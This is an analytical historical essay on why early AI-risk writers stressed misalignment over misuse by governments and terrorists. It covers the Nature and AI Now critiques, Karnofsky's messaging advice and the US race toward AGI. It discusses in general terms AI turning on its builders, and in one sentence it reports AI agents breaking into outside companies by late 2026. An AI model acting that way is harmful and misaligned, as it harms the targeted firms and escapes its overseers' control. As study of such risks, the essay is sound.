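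The early advocates may have had more influence on the goal of the race. A government could try to beat China at chips and drones without building a machine that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. Yet the Commission defined AGI as such a machine, which is close to what the early advocates had been describing since 2000. OpenAI and other companies had also declared it their goal by then, so the commissioners could have taken the idea from them.

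Commercial success was itself partly a result of talk about AI risk, which had helped get both OpenAI and DeepMind started. That talk may therefore have influenced governments through the companies, even if no official read it. The sources cannot show how large this influence was, because nobody knows how good chatbots would have been by 2022 without OpenAI.

The available evidence suggests that Washington became interested in AI mostly because of rivalry with China and the visible success of AI products. Talk about risk and weapons probably had more influence on how officials described the contest than on their interest in it. This judgement could change if the files show that the Commission's members or the president's advisers first became interested through Aschenbrenner.

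### *Nature*'s objection

In June 2023, the journal *Nature* published an editorial criticising talk of AI as an extinction risk. Hundreds of scientists and executives had recently signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety comparing that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine "fuels competition between nations" that want to benefit from AI and control it. It also argued that such talk helped technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, reproduces part of the editorial.

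This objection applies to the early advocates, who may have deliberately avoided mentioning armies and terrorists. If the dangerous message is that AI will be all-powerful, leaving them out gives no protection, because a general can work out for himself what an all-powerful machine would do in a war.

The White House's choice of words in 2026 gives the objection some support. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, saying that the newest systems had outgrown the old name. Bostrom had done more than anyone to popularise "superintelligence" as a name for something that might destroy humanity. Trump's post kept the claim of enormous power but left out the warning, placing the technology alongside the Industrial Revolution and the internet as something in which America must lead.

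But *Nature* proposed a mechanism without measuring its effect, and the Genesis order is a poor example of it. The order refers to scientific discovery and economic growth, which governments have competed for without being told that the prize was all-powerful. The editorial itself said that an arms race in AI-powered military technology was already under way, and armies had wanted that technology for decades.

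Talk of extreme risk may also have encouraged restraint. Bessent's wish to keep human judgement in command of AI restates the control problem in political terms, and the writers who had spent twenty years on that problem probably contributed to his view. The same message seems to have given officials reason both to compete and to talk, but *Nature* considered only its effect on competition.

### The charge that safety organisations helped the military

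Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, make a harsher criticism in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of helping to justify the rapid military use of unreliable systems. They argue that these groups lower safety standards for weapons and other critical systems by invoking an arms race with China and speculative existential risks.

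Khlaaf and Myers West take their standard of comparison from nuclear engineering. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed methods for deciding how much risk from a technology the public should accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year for every million people. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risks, and the public and its representatives should decide which to accept. Starr did this work during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and Myers West do not accept that rivalry with China is a reason to abandon such limits.

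Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have taken this decision for themselves. They also say the field has borrowed terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case" (a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use), and changed their meaning. A military buyer may then believe that a system has passed a demanding test when it has passed a much vaguer one. Khlaaf and Myers West think this would weaken the United States, because an enemy could exploit the faults of systems adopted in a hurry.

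According to this criticism, concern about extinction could lower ordinary standards. A targeting system that sometimes picks the wrong building seems like a small problem compared with the end of humanity or permanent rule by a hostile power. People who reason this way will accept failures that a nuclear regulator would not, and may sincerely believe they are being cautious.

The criticism that people worried about existential risk promoted an AI race applies to some of them better than others. Aschenbrenner argued that America had to win partly for the sake of safety, and Hendrycks and colleagues recommended AI-enabled weapons in a paper about preventing catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman used existential risk to argue for stopping the race, so it is hard to count them among its promoters. The cause of the lower standards is also uncertain. Khlaaf and Myers West also point to the AI industry's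 lobbying power, and companies with products to sell to the armed forces would have pressed for quick adoption even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

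## Later explanations of why misuse came second, 2020–2026

Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Shulman and Muehlhauser do not appear to have publicly explained why they wrote so much more about misalignment than about misuse. Bostrom came closest when he told an interviewer that people can misuse other technologies too, but that a very advanced AI system might in effect misuse itself, a problem he called distinctive. His answer explains why the control problem needed its own literature, but he did not mention generals or terrorists. In another interview, *Letter from Utopia*, he said that the goal of drawing attention to the problem had been achieved and that the challenge was now to channel that attention constructively.

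Other people have said more about motives since 2020, but few of them were describing the years before 2014, and several were advising others on what to say next.

### A conversation in 2013

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) recalls a 2013 conversation in which he asked two leaders of the community around LessWrong why they expected their awareness campaign to help, when it might inspire people to speed up the research they feared. Landau-Taylor names neither, but one was then the head of MIRI. By his account, both already knew the "arms race" argument and agreed it was entirely plausible that the campaign would make things worse. Neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm or seemed very interested in the question.

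This recollection makes Tomasik's friend look less unusual, because Landau-Taylor says many people made the same prediction and nobody found it surprising. But it fits poorly with the explanation that leaders left armies out of their writing for fear of an arms race. If they had, they could have told Landau-Taylor that they were already being careful about the military side, and he reports no such answer. They also kept seeking publicity even though they knew it might backfire.

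But he was asking about publicity for AI risk in general, so weapons may never have come up. He was also recalling a conversation from twelve years earlier, in an essay meant to show that the movement had brought about what it feared. Still, he is closer to the events than most critics. One reader in LessWrong's discussion of the essay noted that he had belonged to the wider community for some time.

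Landau-Taylor admits that people who made the arms-race argument in 2013 had the wrong kind of race in mind. They imagined researchers rushing to beat a credible foreign project, as in the Space Race, but American companies ended up competing for profit. An advocate who avoided discussing armies to prevent a race would have been worrying about the wrong readers.

He also doubts that delay is worth much. He thinks American institutions are getting worse, so putting off AI by five or ten years might leave it to a less competent government. If so, talk that hastens AI does less harm than the strategic argument implies, and there is less reason to avoid it. This does not address the simpler hope that researchers would use the extra years to work on the control problem.

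### Why some people would not campaign against AI weapons

Anthony Aguirre had a practical reason to ask why people worried about AI neglected weapons, since the institute he co-founded was campaigning against them. Aguirre (2020), in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, wrote that he had a strong impression of scepticism among effective altruists, although he had not seen anyone argue the case in detail or in writing. He sorted the objections into three classes:

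- Autonomous weapons would do more good than harm, for example by taking the place of soldiers who would otherwise die.
- They are inevitable, and campaigners can do little about them.
- They are somebody else's problem, and money and effort would achieve more elsewhere.

In a footnote, Aguirre added an argument he thought more pernicious, that a campaign would antagonise the American military and government and reduce the movement's influence on other matters. He replied that military planners risked misjudging these weapons because they heard too little from experts on AI.

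Other effective altruists did state such objections openly. Bogosian argued in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* that the movement should put no effort into a ban. A reader of Aguirre's essay on LessWrong objected that people had historically been far too eager to solve problems with legislation, and that Aguirre's institute had not shown that a law would help here.

Aguirre's list does not include fear of starting a race by talking about weapons or fear of giving terrorists ideas. He would probably have recognised both, because he named arms races and information hazards among the problems that autonomous weapons share with AGI. He was not especially guarded himself. He estimated that small killer drones might cost $100 each, then doubled that for delivery and again because half might fail, giving $400 for each person killed. One long reply disputed the drones' range and the logistics of an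 attack, but did not object to his publishing the estimate.

His list is fairly good evidence that the reluctance he met in 2020 was mostly a matter of priorities. It is weaker evidence about the early advocates, because he was discussing drones that hunt people rather than a superintelligence that wins wars, and because people who stay silent about a subject because it is hazardous may not tell a campaigner why.

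### Misalignment as the safer message

Holden Karnofsky has given the clearest first-person account of choosing one's words about AI carefully for fear of an arms race. He helped run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and wrote years after the early advocates.

Karnofsky (2021), in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, contrasted two ways of thinking about AI that could automate scientific research. In the "caution" frame, the main danger is that haste leads to a bad outcome for everyone. In the "competition" frame, what matters most is which country or company gets there first. The frames often recommend opposite actions, since someone who wants the right country to win will want it to hurry. Karnofsky took both seriously but expected people to overrate competition, because they get excited more easily about good guys beating bad guys than about avoiding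 a shared mistake, and because helping one side win can be lucrative.

Two years later, in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky (2023) described how a warning about AI can backfire. Someone tries to convince a friend that AI could soon be very powerful and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. The friend accepts the first point, which is easier to grasp, but misses the second and sets out to help the right people build AI as fast as possible. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen something like this happen in several significant cases, which he said he should not describe. He worried most about national security officials, who in his view care a lot about staying ahead of other countries and much less about dangers to the whole world.

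He therefore advised against telling people only that AI is important and near, or only that it is dangerous. He preferred to spread the idea that a misaligned AI might turn on all humans, including those who built it. A government that believes this has less reason to want to build AI first.

Karnofsky's advice suggests a motive between keeping quiet about misuse and judging misalignment the greater risk. A writer who fears a race might put misalignment first, without concealing anything, because that warning is the least likely to start one. Karnofsky also ranked misaligned AI as the worst outcome on its merits, so his own case can't be used to tell the two motives apart. His story of the friend illustrates a weakness of the tactic, which is that a reader who thinks the control problem is easy will come away believing only that AI is powerful.

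Karnofsky applied the advice to himself. He wrote in a footnote that he titled his 2021 series "most important century" partly because he expected the time frame to be less exciting to the people he worried about most. He raised misalignment before discussing how soon powerful AI might arrive, and he accepted podcast invitations but did not seek them. His account suggests that one influential writer shaped his public work to avoid encouraging competition. It can't show that Bostrom or Yudkowsky did so fifteen years earlier, when they had no such unfortunate cases to learn from.

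Some forum users went further than Karnofsky. In December 2022, *AGI Timelines in Governance* (Campos and Ace, 2022) suggested that people who expected AGI before 2030 should avoid publicising its risks to the general public. Campos and Ace thought it was hard to explain why AI is dangerous without explaining why it is powerful, so a public campaign might bring governments into the race early. They also thought governments would probably be too slow to do much good before 2030. They were 60% confident that their advice made more sense if AGI was near than if it was far off.

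If AGI was further away, Campos and Ace expected governments to learn of its power anyway, so warnings would do less damage. Tomasik had also thought it safer to raise the subject decades ahead, though his reason was that governments would have time to negotiate. On either view, an advocate in 2005 who expected AI to take several decades had little reason to keep quiet. Campos and Ace added that their advice applied only while governments knew little about AGI. The advice must have lapsed by November 2024, when an official American commission recommended a race to build AGI.

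*Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, posted on LessWrong at about the same time, makes an even more explicit case for silence. An "exfohazard" is information that does harm if a large part of society knows it. Its author argues that a method for giving an AI good goals could give it any other goals too, that whoever controlled the first such system could impose their values on the future permanently, and that most governments, companies and voters would choose badly. The author was happy for the public to hear that AI is dangerous, but wanted the community to "shut up about some aspects of the problem", above all whose preferences an aligned AI would serve.

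Anyone who followed this advice would have written something like the early literature, with a great deal about misalignment and little about who might use an obedient AI. But the author's reason differs from the strategic argument, which assumes that misalignment is the larger danger. This author thought permanent rule by the wrong people would be worse than extinction. So a writer might talk mainly about misalignment because they feared misuse more.

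The early advocates probably did not follow such a rule, because they broke it in print. In 2002, Bostrom described a small group using the first superintelligence to found a repressive world government, and in 2011, Shulman and Armstrong discussed a permanent totalitarian state. The LessWrong author also presented the case as a counterargument to growing enthusiasm for public outreach, which suggests the community had no settled norm on the point. The author proposed instead that a few philosophically educated people "probably sampled from this community" should decide, which gives outsiders good reason to distrust the advice.

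In 2023, after AI risk had become front-page news, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had earlier studied talk of an AI race with Cave, raised a different worry about publicity. If AI capable of causing extinction was still more than ten years away, people in 2028 might look back on the alarm as foolish and stop listening just as the danger became real. To protect their credibility, he wanted the people giving the warnings to be clear about how uncertain the dates were. Some readers replied that AI would go on producing impressive results, so few people would think the warnings foolish. By the end of 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside companies, those readers seemed to have the stronger argument.

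### When terrorism became the respectable subject

By the mid-2020s, some people concerned about AI were talking about misuse to avoid talking about misalignment. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) wrote that they had spent years watching friends in policy circles promote problems such as terrorists using ChatGPT to make biological weapons. Others had suggested talking about job losses or data centres' water use, which also sounded less strange than extinction.

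Yudkowsky and Soares gave four reasons for dropping the tactic:

- People notice when someone is arguing for a concern that he privately considers secondary, and they stop trusting him.
- Politicians do not need the gentler version. Soares described dinners at which people worried about AI brought up terrorists, and an elected official replied that he was more afraid of AI that improved itself and wiped everyone out.
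- Measures against misuse will not stop companies from building a superintelligence that nobody can control.
- There may not be enough time to lead people gradually from familiar dangers to unfamiliar ones.

The third reason is the most relevant to the early period, because Yudkowsky had told Hibbard much the same in 2003. He has held that view for more than twenty years, so a secret motive is hardly needed to explain why he writes about misalignment. The other reasons are advice for 2025, and the man who told the anecdote about the official was promoting a book on extinction.

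Yudkowsky's preference for candour also has limits. In 2001 he advised Spike Jones not to post an idea for a terrorist attack, and MIRI later kept its technical results private. In 2025 he and Soares rejected pretending to care most about something other than one's real concern, but that position doesn't require disclosing dangerous methods.

Advocates have disagreed about whether extinction by a runaway machine or misuse by people sounds more credible, as well as which is worse. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that many people dismiss the whole danger because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. He thinks the more basic problem is the power such a system would give people, including those who want to kill on a vast scale.

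### Likelier, or worse

The simplest alternative to discretion as an explanation is that the early advocates thought misalignment was more likely than misuse. Yudkowsky gave this reason himself when he wrote that few people would destroy the world on purpose, and Hibbard agreed that unsafe AI was the more likely danger.

Nielsen's account of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, shows a weakness in that reasoning. Aum had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them trained in science, and part of its leadership tried to bring about the apocalypse with chemical and biological weapons. Its attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands. Such groups are rare, as Yudkowsky said, and have usually been incompetent, but a capable AI could supply the competence they lack. The number of people who want to kill everyone would then be a poor guide to the danger. Early advocates who expected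 AI to surpass human scientists had reason to see this, and Aum's attacks were already well known.

Later estimates of the risk from misalignment also varied too much to explain why a whole movement emphasized it. Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Some thought there was less than a 5% chance that AI systems failing to do what people intended would drastically damage the future, while others put it above 95%. Someone with an estimate as low as 5% needs another reason to devote a career to misalignment, though opinion among the few early writers may have been more uniform.

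Severity could be a reason to put misuse second, as it was for Shulman and Armstrong in 2011. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations can consider a 5% chance of extinction worse than a much more likely attack that kills millions.

Later studies of military AI suggest that battlefield weapons do rank lower by this measure. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* discusses a short film about swarms of killer drones. Some people had called the film a distraction from what they saw as the real risk, self-improving AI. The paper concludes that drone swarms alone are unlikely to threaten human existence, but that they might become a global catastrophic risk if, among other conditions, drones cost less than a dollar each, defences lagged behind and general AI was slow to arrive. *Military artificial intelligence as contributor to global catastrophic risk* finds much more potential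 for catastrophe in the use of AI with or against nuclear weapons than in the other military uses it considers.

Severity explains well why the early advocates had little interest in robot soldiers, but it explains less well why they wrote so little about permanent tyranny. Karnofsky ranked a struggle between states or coalitions with advanced technology just below misaligned AI, and noted that some versions could be worse, for instance if people who deliberately inflict suffering gained power. A writer who cared only about lasting harm should have given that possibility more space than the early literature did.

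### Leaving weapons to other people

Aguirre's third class of objection, that weapons were somebody else's problem, has some basis. By 2000, armies, diplomats and arms-control experts had worked on weapons for decades, while almost nobody was working on how to give a machine the right goals. A small group that wants to be useful will reasonably choose the neglected problem.

But the experts were not studying AI weapons very much either. In 2020, Aguirre described the field as having few active organisations and little public awareness. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, complained that autonomous weapons had lately received little attention compared with the risks of superintelligence, even though the danger from them was nearer and required fewer assumptions about future technology. In the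 early 2000s, probably nobody in a defence ministry was examining how a superintelligence would affect the balance of power, so if the early advocates left that question to others, they left it to people who had not heard of it.

A division of labour also doesn't easily explain how early advocates treated other weapons. Bostrom discussed nuclear war and engineered disease in his 2002 list, even though far more experts studied those risks than studied AI.

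### Skills, donors and readers

Yudkowsky's background also explains much of his emphasis on an AI's motives over its misuse. According to a profile in Arc, he skipped high school and college to devote himself to bringing about superintelligence, and founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 in the hope of hastening it. Someone who plans to build a mind has to ask how to give it the right motives before asking what an enemy would do with it. His first readers were also people who might build one, and programmers could act on advice about an AI's goals but could do little about a foreign army.

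According to *The misfit prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, the Future of Humanity Institute got a small part of the more than £70 million that James Martin gave Oxford in 2005. The money was enough for a few people for three years, so Bostrom looked for staff who could work across several disciplines. A group of generalists with so little money might well have left military policy alone.

The same people could write about weapons when they wanted to, which counts against this explanation. Bostrom described nanotechnological arms races in detail, though he was no more an expert on them than on AI arms races. Shulman wrote about arms control while working for Yudkowsky's institute. Donors could have discouraged military subjects, but the published accounts of Martin, Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, another important backer of the movement, describe what these donors funded and mention no such request.

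### The misuser who loses control

In the 2003 exchange with Hibbard, Yudkowsky predicted that anyone who built an AI to serve a government's power would lose control of it. If he was right, misuse of a superintelligence is hardly a separate problem from loss of control, because a general who ordered one to win a war would get a misaligned machine that killed everyone, including the general. Writers who believed this had a good reason to explain the control problem to would-be misusers rather than warn the public about them.

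The belief depends on the control problem being very hard. If people solve it, the general gets what he asked for. The belief also concerns only the most powerful systems. In *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a LessWrong discussion, one contributor argued that people could deliberately use AI short of human level to do serious harm, well before a full AGI could do such harm through misalignment. That prediction would not have persuaded Yudkowsky in 2003, because he expected little time between AI that could help a criminal and AI that could defeat everyone. AI instead improved over years, and companies and governments had to deal with misuse of systems that nobody considered superintelligent.

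This explanation also makes it harder to count what the early advocates wrote about misuse. A story in which a dictator builds an AI and it kills him is partly about misuse and partly about misalignment. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, proposes abandoning the distinction. Some early writing that seems to neglect misuse may have been about people with bad intentions whose plans the author expected to fail.

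### The charge that the emphasis protected powerful people

Some critics suspect a less innocent motive, since a public that fears a machine with a will of its own may pay less attention to the companies that own AI and the governments that use it. *Nature* argued in 2023 that talk of extinction weakened the case for regulation. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) called people who warn of extinction some of the industry's biggest champions.

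The financial connections are real. Landau-Taylor names both Thiel and Tallinn as early investors in DeepMind. In 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky got a seat on its board. These people had reasons to prefer a story in which careful companies could save the world.

However, the charge gets the order of events wrong if it is meant to explain what the advocates wrote before 2014. Yudkowsky published his plan for a Friendly AI in 2001, nine years before DeepMind was founded. When Hibbard accused the Singularity Institute in 2003 of ignoring the politics of who would own AI, there was no AI industry of any size for it to protect. Nielsen also considers explanations from self-interest "too glib", because many people worried about extinction have given up fortunes they could have made by building AI. This applies to people in the 2020s, since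 few could have made a fortune from AI in 2001. The emphasis on misalignment may still have suited AI companies later, whatever the reasons of the people who began it.
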